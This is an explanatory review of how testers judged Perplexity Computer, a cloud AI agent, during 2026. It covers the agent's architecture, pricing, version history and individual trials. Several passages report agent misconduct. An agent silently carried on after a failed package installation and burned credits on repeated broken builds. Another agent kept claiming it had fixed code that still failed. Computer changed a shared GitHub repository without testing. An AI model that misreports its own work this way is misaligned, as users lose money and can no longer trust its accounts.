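# How reviewers and early users judged Perplexity Computer

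## What was launched in February 2026 and who tested it

Perplexity Computer is an AI agent, meaning software that takes a goal in plain words and carries it out over many steps with little supervision, using a browser, programs and online accounts. Perplexity, known for a search engine that answers questions with cited text, launched it on 25 February 2026. Computer runs in Perplexity's cloud, and people use it through the company's website and apps. At launch, only subscribers to the $200-a-month Max plan could use it.

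Computer launched into a market that already had several similar agents. OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that people install on their own machines, had gone viral earlier that month. Anthropic already offered Claude Code for programming and Claude Cowork for office work, and Manus, another cloud agent, had been available since March 2025. Perplexity pitched Computer as a way to do this kind of work with no setup, and with models from several companies instead of one.

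Early verdicts differed widely. The product manager Karo (2026), in *Perplexity Computer*, reported that she had two small web apps, four packets of research and an automation by the end of launch night. A week later Moore (2026), in *Perplexity Computer Review*, described spending two days and $200 in credits (the unit in which Perplexity charges for Computer's work), on top of the subscription, on a single web page. Both had asked Computer to build something for the web, so the difference can't be explained simply by one using it for research and the other for programming.

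### From one request to a finished file

Perplexity's help page *What is Computer?* gives a sample request that uses most of Computer's parts: research our five main competitors, compare their prices, put the findings into slides and e-mail the slides to the team.

The request goes first to the orchestrator, the model that splits a goal into parts and assigns each one. At launch this was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The slides have to wait for the comparison, which has to wait for the prices. But research on one competitor doesn't depend on research on another, so the orchestrator starts sub-agents, separate agents that each do one part of the task, to research all five at once. Moore gave the example of ten competitors, for which Computer starts ten sub-agents, each with its own model, and then combines their findings. According to Techzine, one sub-agent can also draft a document while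 another is still collecting the data for it, and Computer creates more sub-agents when it runs into a problem.

Computer's research draws on Perplexity's older search business. Karo counted seven types of search running in parallel (web, academic, people, image, video, shopping and social) and noted that Computer reads full pages as well as the snippets in search results. This helps with price comparisons, since a snippet may well omit the price.

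All this happens in a sandbox, an isolated machine in Perplexity's cloud where the sub-agents run programs and store files. The comparison table becomes a PowerPoint file in this sandbox. In March 2026, Moore found a modest Linux system with two virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, with the programming tools Python and Node.js and the video tool ffmpeg already installed. Because the work doesn't run on the user's own machine, a task can continue after the laptop is shut.

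Long tasks are also difficult because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Computer handles this by compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. Anything the summary leaves out is no longer in the model's input, so the quality of the summaries is very important on a job that lasts days.

The last step needs a connector, a link that lets the agent read from or act in another service. With the user's permission, Computer sends the slides through the user's Gmail account. Perplexity advertised more than 400 connectors at launch, to services including Slack, GitHub and Notion. In the help page's example, Computer does the research, makes the table and slides, and sends the e-mail in a single session, with no step for a person to read the slides before they go out. A wrong price is a more serious mistake once the agent has mailed it to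 the whole team than when it is only in a file on the user's screen.

Computer can also repeat such a job on a schedule, or start one when a condition is met, such as a change in a flight's status. It keeps the user's preferences between sessions.

### The models and the argument for using many

Perplexity said that Computer drew on 19 models. VentureBeat and Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, named the same six and gave them the same jobs:

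| Model at launch | Maker | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Orchestration and coding |
| Gemini | Google | Deep research |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Recall over long texts, wide web search |
| Grok | xAI | Light tasks where speed matters |
| Nano Banana | Google | Images |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | Video |

Under this division of labour, Gemini would do most of the competitor research in the sample request, while Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated the overall task. Users can override the orchestrator's choices by assigning models to subtasks themselves. Perplexity also uses Chinese open-source models. According to VentureBeat, it runs these in its own American data centres after further training.

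At a press briefing in San Francisco, Perplexity's executives justified using so many models by arguing that models were growing more specialised. One of them called Claude Opus 4.6 "a terrible writer" while praising its code. As evidence, they cited usage by business customers. In January 2025, more than 90 percent of those customers' tasks on Perplexity went to two models; by December no model had more than 25 percent. The executives attributed part of the shift to Perplexity's software, which had become better at choosing a model for each query, so the figures partly reflect Perplexity's own choices. The figures also describe separate queries, while Computer splits a single job among several models and combines their work. Only side-by-side tests can show whether this gives better results than using one good model throughout.

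### What Perplexity promised

Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, announced that Computer "unifies every current capability of AI into a single system".

One claim was that Computer could work for long periods. Goldman, who interviewed Srinivas on launch day, described a tool that works "for hours or even months". Perplexity said Computer could stay in the background and interrupt only when it needed an answer. The company had by then run thousands of tasks internally, from publishing web copy to building apps. Srinivas wrote in his launch post of about two months of quiet work on the product. If Computer had existed for only about that long, hardly any task can have run for months before launch, and the claim described what the design allows rather than what had been tested.

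The other was ease of use. "Even your mom can text on the app and delegate tasks," Srinivas told Goldman, and he contrasted this with OpenClaw, which Perplexity's own engineers had taken a long time to set up. VentureBeat gave an example that is demanding for a beginner's tool, a request to plan a week in Japan by finding flights under $1,200, building the itinerary and reserving the restaurants. A person with no technical knowledge can judge whether the itinerary looks pleasant, but would have to check each booking to know that it exists. The launch claims covered how easily a non-expert can start a task, but not how easily they can notice that it has gone wrong, which may be harder.

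Max subscribers paid $200 a month, which included 10,000 credits. Karo also recorded a one-time bonus of 20,000 credits for early adopters, which expired after 30 days, so they had three times the normal allowance in their first month. Perplexity later listed bonuses of 35,000 credits for Max and 4,000 for the $20 Pro plan, also valid for 30 days. Pro and business customers were to get access within weeks. One Pro subscriber, commenting under Karo's article, remembered seeing Computer in his account for about a day before it was limited to the more expensive plan.

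### Who tested it

Much of the coverage in the first days involved no testing. VentureBeat attended the press briefing and Goldman spoke to the chief executive, but neither reported giving Computer a task. Their articles are good evidence of what Perplexity said it had built, but not of whether it worked. Moore dismissed most of the first week's coverage as rewritten press releases or Reddit complaints about the bill.

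First-hand tests are fewer, and they come mostly from people who write newsletters or work for software companies. Karo, who writes the newsletter Product with Attitude, published a review within a day of the launch. Karo discloses no payment from Perplexity but admits to having gushed about the company before and to going "all-in" on Comet, its web browser, from the first day. The review is still useful because it includes the prompts, the time the two apps took to build and a complaint about the watermark Computer put on them. But the trial lasted only one night, and someone already fond of a product will tend to pick tasks that suit it.

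*Perplexity Computer Just KILLED Claude Code (Side-by-Side Test)* (Gu, 2026) appeared just as quickly and is dated 26 February, one day after release. Such a strong headline so early is a reason to look at the test's outputs and ignore its verdict.

Moore, by contrast, had a commercial reason to criticize Computer. She tested it for several days on research, content, connectors and a website, and published her review on 4 March on the blog of her employer, Builder.io. Builder.io sells a tool for building websites with AI, and the article ends by recommending it for that job, which she found was Computer's weakest. Her criticism of Computer's web development therefore deserves some caution, but it is more credible because she named the software that failed and explained how the failure increased the bill. Her praise for Computer's research and general office work did not harm her employer's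 business, and she had no obvious reason to invent it.

*Perplexity Computer vs Claude Code vs Cowork vs Manus* (2026), a broader trial from the newsletter AI Blew My Mind, gave four agents the same two prompts, one for a report on a New York property and one for a news app. Four AI models then ranked the results without being told which agent had produced each one. The writer disclosed receiving bonus credits from Manus when readers signed up through a referral link, but Manus came last in both tasks, so any influence from the credits is hard to see. A more serious problem is that the writer had no Manus Pro plan and could test only Manus 1.6 Lite, while Pro subscribers get more powerful models. The article also refers readers to Karo's guide to saving credits. These testers read one another, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than if they did not.

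Karo's trial was again the longest. In *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027*, Karo (2026) looked back in November on nine months of near-daily use. None of the other testers used Computer for more than several days, so she is the only source on its reliability over time. By her own count, her launch article drew 106,000 reads in 90 days, which gives her some stake in keeping readers interested in Computer, though a scathing review might have drawn as many.

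Most subscribers don't write newsletters, so their posts should correct for all this. The posts can show that a complaint is common, but they are poor evidence of its cause. Moore objected that people on Reddit complained about cost without explaining what they had tried to do. Without knowing the task, readers can't tell whether a large bill came from a fault in Computer or from a very large request. Satisfied customers also have less reason to post.

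Perplexity estimated that Computer had saved its internal teams $1.6 million in labour costs and done 3.25 years of work in four weeks, according to NeuronFeed. The estimate drew on more than 16,000 queries, far more than any reviewer could run, but Perplexity calculated it by comparison with benchmarks from consultancies and universities, so the result depends on how long the company assumed a person would have taken. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), a more formal study published in June, used production data from Perplexity's search engine and from Computer. Such data can show what thousands of people do with an agent, which no single test can, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis unless Perplexity shares the records.

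### Which version they tested

Perplexity Computer changed so often in 2026 that a test without a date is nearly useless. Most of the dates below come from the timeline in Karo's November review. TestingCatalog (2026) reported that Perplexity had unveiled the Mac version, and MacRumors' *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* (2026) covered its extension to cheaper plans.

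| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 25 February | Computer launches for Max subscribers, with Claude Opus 4.6 as orchestrator |
| 11 March | Perplexity unveils Personal Computer, a version for the Mac that can use local files and applications |
| 13 March | Computer opens to all Pro subscribers |
| 16 April | Personal Computer reaches all Max subscribers |
| 4 May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replaces Claude Opus 4.7 as the default orchestrator |
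| 7 May | Personal Computer reaches Pro and Enterprise subscribers |
| May | Plan previews arrive: Computer shows a written plan before an expensive task |
| 15 July | All sessions move to a new sandbox, called SPACE |
| 17 September | Users can set the effort: Light, Standard, High, Ultra or Custom |
| 20 October | Local mode lets both the model and the agent run on a Mac |
| 5 November | Teammates, a feature for automated and recurring work, arrives for Max subscribers |
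| 9 November | Paid Pro plans begin to include a weekly amount of Computer use |

Pro subscribers got Computer itself in March and the Mac version in May, so "Pro access" can refer to either date. A heading in Karo's *Perplexity Computer in May 2026* (2026) says the orchestrator changed three times in 68 days, but the timeline shows three orchestrators and only two changes, from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 and then to GPT-5.5.

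Karo's launch-night test, Gu's comparison and Moore's website all belong to the first row of the table. All three testers used the original orchestrator and sandbox, with no plan preview to warn them before an expensive task. The four-way comparison was probably written after 13 March, because it mentions the bonus credits for Pro subscribers. Karo's November review appeared on the 12th, a week after Teammates came out. Unless she had early access, she had used that feature for only a few days, though she had used the rest of the product for nine months. Moore's builds failed in a sandbox that Perplexity has since replaced. Those failures are still good evidence about the product in March, but only a new test could show whether the same fault would recur in the new sandbox.

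## The favourable view: it finishes research and office work

Testers who liked Perplexity Computer mostly asked it to gather information from many places and turn it into a report, a dashboard, a slide deck or something similar. Computer usually produced the file quickly, and the testers usually found it good enough to work from. Even Moore, whose website went badly, praised it for general office work. These tests are good evidence that Computer finishes such jobs, but much weaker evidence that what it wrote was true, because hardly any of the testers described checking it.

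### Two apps in half an hour

The best-documented success of the first days is a pair of small web apps that Karo built on launch night. She gave Computer a file with her newsletter's brand guidelines and asked for a callout box, a panel that sets off a piece of text in an article. When she was happy with the box, she asked for an app that would make more in the same style, with a live preview and a way to export each one as an image. At her request, Computer also built a similar app for tables, with controls for the columns and rows. She then used a single command to have Computer put the code for both in her account on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. The whole process, from storing the guidelines to having both apps on GitHub, took her less than 30 minutes.

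The task suited Computer because the apps, by her description, only draw boxes and tables. They have no user accounts, payments or stored customer data, so very little could break without her noticing. She had approved a sample before asking for the first app, so Computer had an exact model to copy. The apps also contain no factual claims, so she could judge them by eye, for example by checking that the green border matched her brand. Her one complaint was about the watermark, which she planned to teach Computer to leave off.

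Karo's four research packets are harder to assess, because she didn't name their subjects or report checking any of their claims. She thought the research was the best part of Computer, and guessed that most other reviewers would overlook it in favour of websites and video. She advised asking Computer more questions, such as what its sources disagree on and which source is the most critical. This is a good way to find disputes, but a poor way to find a mistake that all the sources share, or one that a model introduced while summarising them, because the system that made the mistake also answers the question.

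She also counted one automation but didn't say what it did. One night would have been too short to test it anyway, since an automation is meant to keep working unattended.

### The same reviewer after nine months

Karo kept using Computer after the launch. By the middle of March she had made infographics, more automations and a tool for her readers' community. Karo (2026), in *I Tested Perplexity Computer Hard. Here’s How I’d Save Credits Now*, called it "one of the most impressive AI products I've tested this year", and also one of the easiest ways to spend a lot of money. In November Karo gave it these scores:

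| Category | Score out of 10 | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research to a finished file | 9 | Sub-agents work in parallel, cite sources and produce real files |
| Small apps and dashboards | 7 | First versions come fast, but repeated attempts to put them online are expensive |
| Automation and recurring work | 7 | It works, but someone has to check the runs |
| Cost predictability | 5 | Plan previews and monthly caps help, but the cost per task still swings |
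| Privacy and security | 7 | A local mode and an open-source sandbox, but Perplexity keeps consumers' data by default |
| Overall | 7.5 | Worth it for research-heavy work that the user reviews before it goes out |

The five categories average 7, so she gave research extra weight in her overall score. She recommended Computer to product managers, analysts, builders, writers and people who run a business alone. She told developers who mainly write code and need a fixed price per task to skip it.

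The scorecard is the best evidence that the early enthusiasm lasted through daily use. Perplexity changed both the orchestrator and the sandbox during those months, but Karo still liked research most. That makes it less likely that the strength came from one model, such as Claude Opus 4.6. Her standards had also gone up, and she joked about her launch night that today she would complain it took all night.

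But the scores are one person's impressions. Karo didn't publish a count of tasks that succeeded and failed, and a 9 for research doesn't mean that nine facts in ten were right. Cited sources make errors easier to find, but only if someone opens them and reads the relevant passages. Karo recommends the product only for work the user reviews first. After nine months, she still thought people had to check automations too, which reduces the effort saved by a weekly report that runs by itself.

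### Dossiers, clips and a Mac

Other users had similar results with quite different material. In *Find viral social clips and turn them into captioned videos*, Mink used Computer to look for popular posts on X and Reddit and to prepare video for social media. Within minutes, Computer found and transcribed the video, suggested which passages were most likely to spread, and added captions. Mink, who had little experience with video, would otherwise have needed several apps.

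This is a strong case for Computer, because someone who can't edit video can still tell whether a finished clip is good and check the captions by watching it with the sound on. The suggestions about what will go viral are predictions, though, and Mink would have had to post the clips to test them.

Facts about a person are harder to check. The presenter of the video *the easiest ai agent setup ive ever seen* had Computer write a 16-page PDF on a guest, build an interactive website from one prompt, send a regular morning briefing through Slack and fill in a Notion database. The video moves on from the PDF after a little over two minutes, which is long enough to show that it looks professional but not to check 16 pages about someone's career. A host who relies on it risks repeating an error in front of the guest. The briefing gets less than a minute, and a demonstration can't show whether it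 will still arrive and be accurate after a month.

A favourable review from July 2026 tested Personal Computer, the later version for the Mac, though it is sometimes read as another success for Computer. The reviewer gave it five tasks and was impressed enough to promise to do it again. AInauten's *I gave Perplexity's agentic AI 5 complex tasks*, a short digest of the review, leaves out the reviewer's name and the five tasks, so readers can't tell what Personal Computer finished or whether anyone checked the results. AInauten sensibly cautions that one review is little evidence about long runs, logins and failures.

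The review may be good news for people who bought the Mac version, Personal Computer, in the summer, but it isn't evidence about what Max subscribers got at launch. According to MacRumors, Personal Computer can work through a to-do list, sort a messy downloads folder and compare files on the Mac with information on the web. It has a good deal in common with the original Computer, since it still does the heavy processing on Perplexity's servers. But sorting a folder mostly tests whether an agent can handle local files, which Computer couldn't reach at all in February. The default orchestrator had also changed by the time of the review.

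### The business tests and who ran them

The most detailed accounts of office work come from Mejba Ahmed, a software developer who sells AI and automation services. His articles mix two people's tests, which take some effort to tell apart.

In *I Gave Perplexity Computer My To-Do List for a Week*, published on 14 March, Ahmed (2026) described three business tasks and credited them to the entrepreneur Jack Roberts. Ahmed wrote that he had run "similar tests" himself. Some time after the end of July, he revised the article, removing Roberts's name and presenting the same three tasks as items from his own to-do list.

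The tasks were most likely Roberts's, which would make Ahmed's account of them second-hand. One was to compare ten companies that sell speech-to-text software, and Voice AI Space lists a Jack Roberts as a co-founder of Glaido, which makes a dictation app. Another was to find partners for an AI automation business, and Roberts built one, according to the show notes for The AI Podcast's *You’re Not Ready for the Next Phase of AI Agent*. The name is common, but if both sources mean the same man, he was researching his own competitors and potential partners. Roberts has a reason to like tools of this kind, since the podcast advertises a guide to earning $25,000 a month with AI.

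Another task was to find five possible partners, research each one and present the findings as a web page. Computer produced a complete set of company profiles, with contact details and an estimate of what each partnership might be worth, in a format clean enough to share with a team. Its choice of companies was weaker. It favoured firms with affiliate programmes, which pay a commission for referrals, but Ahmed thought a consultancy would get more from firms whose customers overlapped with its own.

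The speech-to-text dashboard impressed Ahmed most. Computer collected user numbers, ratings and prices for the ten companies, summarised what customers praised and criticised in reviews, and built a working page that the reader could filter. The dashboard cost 400 to 500 credits, or $4 to $5 at Perplexity's rate. Ahmed judged it good enough to bring to a strategy meeting.

The third task was to scan Reddit for popular posts about people's troubles with AI and suggest businesses that might solve them. Computer's most interesting finding was that people worry about AI inventing facts, which might create a market for tools that verify its output. Both men found this insightful. The idea is a reasonable starting point, though angry posts don't show that people would pay for a solution. The three tasks used about 1,300 credits, 13 percent of a Max subscriber's monthly allowance.

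Ahmed doesn't report that Roberts checked the prices in the table of his competitors, though as co-founder of a dictation company Roberts would be well placed to spot a wrong one. Ahmed wrote that every dashboard, research summary and e-mail draft from his own tests needed editing by a person, including "correcting subtle errors in company data". He gave no examples and no count, so an error rate can't be calculated. Still, this is the clearest admission from a favourable reviewer that the files Computer returned contained mistakes.

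Ahmed advised setting aside 15 to 20 minutes to review each complex result. The dashboard gives a user count, a rating and a price for each of ten companies. Checking those 30 figures in 20 minutes allows 40 seconds each and leaves no time for the summaries of customer reviews, so a person would probably check a handful and trust the rest. That may be fine for a first look at a market, but it would be a bad way to set a price.

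Ahmed found that tasks combining research with an action in another service, such as researching competitors and then e-mailing a summary, used more credits and gave worse results than tasks that did one thing. Perplexity's help page offers research followed by an e-mail as a sample request, but Ahmed had most success with the research half. He got little value from e-mail drafts because he could write them faster himself. He decided to keep his subscription for another month, mainly for the research on competitors, and to cancel if he stopped finding new uses.

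Another of his stories, about sponsorship e-mails, is too doubtful to count for or against Computer. In *I Paid $200 to Test Perplexity Computer. Worth It?*, Ahmed (2026) described how Computer found the right contacts at ten companies and wrote to them from his Gmail account to offer podcast sponsorship. The article is dated 26 February, one day after the launch, yet it describes what he had learned by the end of his first month with Computer. A wrong date could explain that, but not why the March article treats his week of testing as his first, or why he sent all ten e-mails unchanged in one article and found that every draft needed editing in the other. It isn't clear who ran this test or when. The same doubt applies to a search of fifty investment firms, which appears in the February article and the revised to-do list but not in the March original.

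### The brief that Computer misread

In both versions of the to-do article, Ahmed describes a failure he experienced himself. He asked Computer to research "high-growth SaaS companies", meaning subscription software companies with fast-rising revenue. Computer instead looked for the companies with the most employees, and the run used roughly 200 credits. Ahmed says Computer never asked him a clarifying question on this or any other task that week, and Roberts named this as his main frustration too.

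At Perplexity's rate, 200 credits is $2, so the money hardly matters. The more serious problem is that a list of large, well-known software companies is a believable answer to a question about high growth, and some of them may well have been growing quickly. Ahmed noticed the error because he knew what he was looking for. Someone new to the industry, who has the most to gain from handing over the research, might have used the list in a meeting.

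Computer's way of dividing the work offers little protection against this. The orchestrator has to interpret the request before splitting it up, so it passes any misreading to all the sub-agents. Ten sub-agents can all look up headcounts correctly and agree with each other even if headcount was the wrong thing to look up.

Ahmed's experience doesn't quite contradict Perplexity's promise that Computer would interrupt when it needed an answer. A model requests clarification only if it detects an ambiguity, and here Computer seems to have used one interpretation from the start.

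Ahmed argues in Computer's defence that precise requests prevent the problem. When he spelled out the criteria, format and limits, he found the results consistently strong. In one of his better requests, he asked for a sortable table of eight companies that sell automation to small businesses, with each company's founding year, funding, prices, number of integrations, latest customer rating and one complaint from a review. The request took him three minutes to write. He saved such requests as templates, spending 15 to 20 minutes refining each one, and reused them with new details. Karo gave similar advice on launch night, telling users to be exact about the result they want and leave the method to Computer.

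This advice works well for the columns of a table, but less well for a word that the writer doesn't know is ambiguous. "High-growth" probably seemed clear to Ahmed until he saw the list. A template helps only the next time, after the writer has learned from the mistake which word to define.

The reviewers also disagree about whether Computer would remember the correction by itself. Karo described a memory that lasts between sessions and covers past work. Ahmed found that each task started from nothing except a box of standing instructions limited to 1,500 characters. If he was right, users have to put a definition of "high-growth" in that box or in every new request.

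By late March, users could make Computer check in with them before carrying out a task, though most never touched the setting, according to Product Growth, a newsletter for product managers. The misread brief was therefore partly a result of the default setting. Ahmed predicted in his March article that Perplexity would add a planning step within six months, and it introduced plan previews in May.

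A preview would have caught his mistake if he had read in the plan that Computer would rank companies by number of employees, but not if the plan had said only that it would research high-growth companies. Perplexity also designed previews for expensive tasks, which may not include a $2 search. Ahmed's revised article still describes an agent that never asks. But it also still describes Computer as limited to Max subscribers, more than four months after Pro subscribers got it, so it is a poor guide to how later versions behave.

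## The unfavourable view: it fails at software and connected services

On launch day, *Perplexity launches 'Computer' super agent* (Jones, 2026) described Computer as an agent that could create a website, write a report or generate a dataset. Most of the early praise was for reports and datasets. Moore tried using it to create a website, and her review of 4 March is the most detailed early account of Computer going wrong. Because she is a developer, she could also work out why it went wrong.

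### One web page in two days

Moore asked for a basic website using Payload CMS, a content management system, which is software that a site's owner uses to write and store its content. Payload needs many packages of ready-made code from other programmers. A tool called npm downloads them, and running its install command is one of the first steps in such a project.

The installation failed silently in Computer's sandbox. Computer didn't report the failure and carried on with a site that couldn't run. It tested each version by sending the code to Vercel, a hosting service that builds a preview of a site and puts it online. Each preview took two to three minutes. The builds were broken, so Computer kept changing something and sending another. This used a full month's allowance of 10,000 credits.

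Moore then went through the logs, found the faulty installation and fixed it by hand. After that, Computer could start a development server, which runs the site inside the sandbox and shows changes almost at once. Its work got much better, and the site eventually worked. At Perplexity's rate of 100 credits to the dollar, the broken builds cost half of the $200 she spent over the two days.

Waiting for Vercel explains only a small part of the two days. Moore mentions dozens of failed builds and retries, but even fifty previews at three minutes each would take only two and a half hours. More of the time probably went into changing code that wasn't causing the problem. She wrote that she wouldn't use Computer this way for coding again without significant improvements.

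Computer compacted the conversation several times over the two days, and Moore found that it retained the project's context throughout. She called its compaction among the best she had seen.

### Why the agent repeated its mistake

An agent works in a loop in which the model chooses an action, such as running a command, receives the result as text, and uses that text to choose the next action. The model can respond to a failed installation if the result includes a clear error message. Without one, the conversation contains an instruction to install the packages and nothing to suggest that they are missing.

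If the model has wrongly recorded that the packages are installed, a broken build looks like a fault in the code. The model rewrites the code, but the packages are still missing, so the next build breaks and the model rewrites the code again. A good memory doesn't help with this, because a summary can record the goal accurately and still include the error about the packages.

Moore's repair is the best evidence for this explanation. She fixed the installation while keeping the same project and agent, and the work improved straight away. Computer could apparently write the site all along, but it had been getting misleading feedback. Once the development server ran, error messages referred to real faults in the code and arrived much sooner.

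Moore's statement that Computer had no other way to test its work is not quite complete. She found evidence of the failed installation in the logs, and she also reported that Computer can run a development server and open the site in its own browser if the user asks. With packages missing, the server would probably have failed too, but that failure would have pointed much more directly to the cause. An experienced developer would probably have checked the installation after a few broken builds. Computer needed a rule to stop after several similar failures and either check its assumptions or ask for help.

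Repeated attempts also get more expensive as a conversation gets longer. *Why Your Perplexity Credits Vanish (and How to Make 10K Last)* (Karo, June 2026) reports that a website audit cost Karo about 40 credits in a new conversation, but 200 to 320 at the fiftieth message of a long one. The model rereads the earlier messages each time, including those unrelated to the audit. Compaction should limit this growth, but Moore had no way to clear or summarise the conversation herself.

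Other companies' agents can get stuck in the same way. In *Urgent*, a refund request on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity described spending three hours on one problem. The agent kept saying it had fixed the error, but the code kept failing, and the attempts used up the user's paid credits. Switching from Claude to Gemini 3.1 didn't help, and neither did telling the agent to test the code before delivering it. This is one angry customer's account, but if it is accurate, missing feedback can't be the only cause of such loops, because the user knew the code was failing and had asked for tests.

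### A codebase of 280,000 lines

The largest software job in the early reports came from a subscriber on Reddit. According to Karo, who retold the story on 13 March, the subscriber asked Computer to find and fix the bugs in a 280,000-line Python program. The run took about 40 minutes and used 21,000 credits. Computer then used another 2,000 trying to upload the result to GitHub. The total of 23,000 credits is more than two months of a Max subscriber's normal allowance.

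Computer may have used 21,000 credits because the request was very large. The credits cost about 75 cents per thousand lines, which could be a bargain if Computer found serious bugs and fixed them properly. Karo doesn't say whether it did, or whether the program came with automated tests, which would have let Computer check that its repairs hadn't broken anything else.

The subscriber spent 2,000 credits ($20) on the upload, apparently without success, and that is harder to excuse. Sending code to GitHub is routine, and Karo had done it for both her small apps with a single command on launch night. The subscriber's problem sounds like the loop in Moore's project, although Karo doesn't report what went wrong.

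Karo herself had run into only one loop, a mild one. She advised people to leave Computer unattended only on kinds of work it had already done well, and to watch it on new tasks, especially code-heavy ones. This advice is sensible, but following it takes away some of the benefit of an agent that works in the background.

### Software projects that worked

In *Perplexity Computer Review (2026)*, Vargas reported a much better result. He asked for a dashboard of the open pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval) in a public GitHub repository. The dashboard had to rank the requests by how long they had been open, refresh daily and be available at a public address without a login.

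Computer confirmed that the repository was public and built the page. It then tested the page with Playwright, a browser automation tool, found that part of the page displayed badly on phones, and fixed this before putting the page online. The job took about seven minutes and 295 credits. Vargas doesn't say whether the daily refresh kept working.

Computer checked its work on the dashboard in the sandbox before sending it anywhere, a step Moore's project lacked for a long time. The dashboard was also technically simpler, because it ran entirely in the visitor's browser and so had no content management system to install.

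Vargas also mentions an independent reviewer who lost 10,000 credits on a failed deployment because the connection to Vercel kept timing out. The amount and the hosting service match Moore's story, but the cause doesn't. This is probably Moore's case retold inaccurately, so it shouldn't count as a second one.

A test from June succeeded with help from another company's coding agent. In *Trying Out Perplexity Max*, Jiakai (2026) describes using Computer to build a one-page birthday website with greetings, a letter, a photo gallery and candles that visitors could light. The sandbox came with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, installed but not logged in. Jiakai had Computer update Codex, connected it to a ChatGPT account and chose Claude Opus 4.8 as the orchestrator. Claude then gave the instructions, and GPT-5.5 wrote the code in Codex.

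Jiakai thought the page turned out well but that using Computer to direct Codex was unnecessary, since a person could run Claude Code and Codex together on their own machine. The result is good evidence that Computer can direct another agent through a small project, but weaker evidence of its own coding ability, because Codex wrote the code.

| Test | Project | How a fault would show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
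| Karo, February | Two small apps for making images | On the screen, in a live preview | Both finished in under 30 minutes |
| Moore, by 4 March | One page using Payload CMS | In a Vercel preview, after two to three minutes | Worked after two days and a repair by hand |
| Reddit user, by 13 March | Bug fixes in 280,000 lines of code | Not reported | Run ended, upload ran into trouble, quality of fixes unknown |
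| Vargas, undated | Dashboard of pull requests | In an automatic browser check | Finished in about seven minutes |
| Jiakai, June | Birthday page | On the finished page | Finished, with Codex doing the coding |

Size alone doesn't explain these results, since Moore's site was also a single page. She had trouble with parts that visitors never see, namely the packages, the content management system and the link to the host. The three clear successes had far fewer of these hidden parts, and their faults were easy to see. A missing photo or badly placed button is obvious on a birthday page, but nobody can tell by looking at 280,000 lines of code whether the bugs are gone.

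For this kind of work, Perplexity's promise of an agent that needs no technical knowledge holds only while nothing goes wrong. Karo's apps worked, so she didn't have to diagnose anything, but Moore's project recovered only after she had read the logs. Moore thought a non-developer would have kept spending credits indefinitely. That overstates the financial risk, because by Karo's account Computer pauses at the user's spending limit and buys more credits only if the user turns that option on. But a beginner would still have had no website and wouldn't have known why.

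These causes are hard to separate because there were so few tests and each successful project was small, simple underneath and easy to inspect. Moore's repair is more informative than the comparison between projects because it changed one thing partway through a single job.

### What users could see in later versions

Moore's broader complaint was that she couldn't watch the site take shape. The sandbox had no live preview, so Computer had to send the site to Vercel whenever she wanted to check the design. Her employer, Builder.io, has an obvious interest in this complaint, because she recommends its competing tool partly for its live preview.

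But the problem lasted at least until June, when Jiakai made much the same complaint three months later in a review on a personal blog. When Computer needed to log in to the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, Jiakai received the login code as a screenshot. Jiakai disliked getting only pictures of the cloud machine's desktop and wanted to view the desktop itself, as Manus allows.

Jiakai was also less happy than Moore with Computer's memory. Unless the user turned on a larger context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), Computer compacted the conversation often and could lose important information. Moore's praise was based on one long project in March, with an earlier orchestrator. Both reports could be right, but Moore's doesn't guarantee that later versions will retain information as well over a two-day job.

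Perplexity did fix some of the trouble with putting a site online. Karo reports in *Perplexity Computer in May 2026* that users could publish a site or app from within Computer, at a Perplexity address. She had done so four times and liked it for personal and internal tools. This avoids Vercel and most of the setup, but it's less useful to a company that already has a website with another host.

The same update made Computer show which lines it had added to or removed from a file. That helps a developer catch a bad edit, but it wouldn't reveal a package that had never been installed. Karo still counted repeated attempts to put apps online as a weakness in her November scores, but she didn't describe the failures, so they may not have been silent like Moore's.

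### Connectors and the code repository

Moore described her experience with three of Computer's connectors, and all three gave her trouble:

- **Vercel:** The connector couldn't reach her personal team, and she had to log in again at the start of every session.
- **Ahrefs:** This service analyses how websites perform in search engines. The connector returned only backlinks, which are links from other sites, and none of the keyword research or site audits she needed.
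- **GitHub:** She gave up on the official connector, created an access token (a kind of password for programs) and gave it to the agent directly.

Vercel's expiring login is the most serious of these problems for an agent meant to work alone. Moore was at her desk and could log in again, but a task running overnight would have to wait for the user. She also couldn't tell whether the Ahrefs limit came from the connector or from her Ahrefs plan.

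Three connectors out of more than 400 is a small sample, but if one connector in ten were faulty, three chosen at random would all be faulty only once in a thousand tries. Moore's choices weren't random, however. She tested specialised tools that a web developer would use, and popular office services may well have worked better. Her results are a good reason to test a connector before relying on it, but they don't give a failure rate for the whole catalogue.

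Moore also thought Computer worked strangely once it had access to GitHub. It added and removed files directly in the remote repository without testing the changes locally, so anyone else using the repository could have received a change before anybody knew whether it worked. A developer normally copies the code to another machine, makes changes on a separate branch and tests them before sending them back.

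Moore blamed the number of models, arguing that an agent using 19 of them for every kind of task will write worse code. That seems doubtful, because Perplexity had assigned both coding and orchestration to one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Computer's default procedure is a more likely cause. It set up a development server when Moore asked for one, so it could follow the normal steps but didn't always start with them.

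The sandbox also kept no permanent settings, so every session began from the same standard machine. She liked this because it made faults easier to reproduce, but her passwords for other services didn't carry over. She stored them in an encrypted repository instead, and setting that up used credits too. In June, Jiakai reported that Perplexity still deleted each session's machine at the end of the task.

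### Later tests of the connectors

Connectors seem to have improved after March, though unevenly. Vargas wrote that they had become more reliable by July. He found that Gmail, Slack and Notion worked well but less common business services were inconsistent. His article is hard to date because it carries an update from 3 November but still describes the Mac version as limited to Max subscribers, which hadn't been true since May. He also sells custom AI agents to businesses, so he has some interest in pointing out the limits of a ready-made one.

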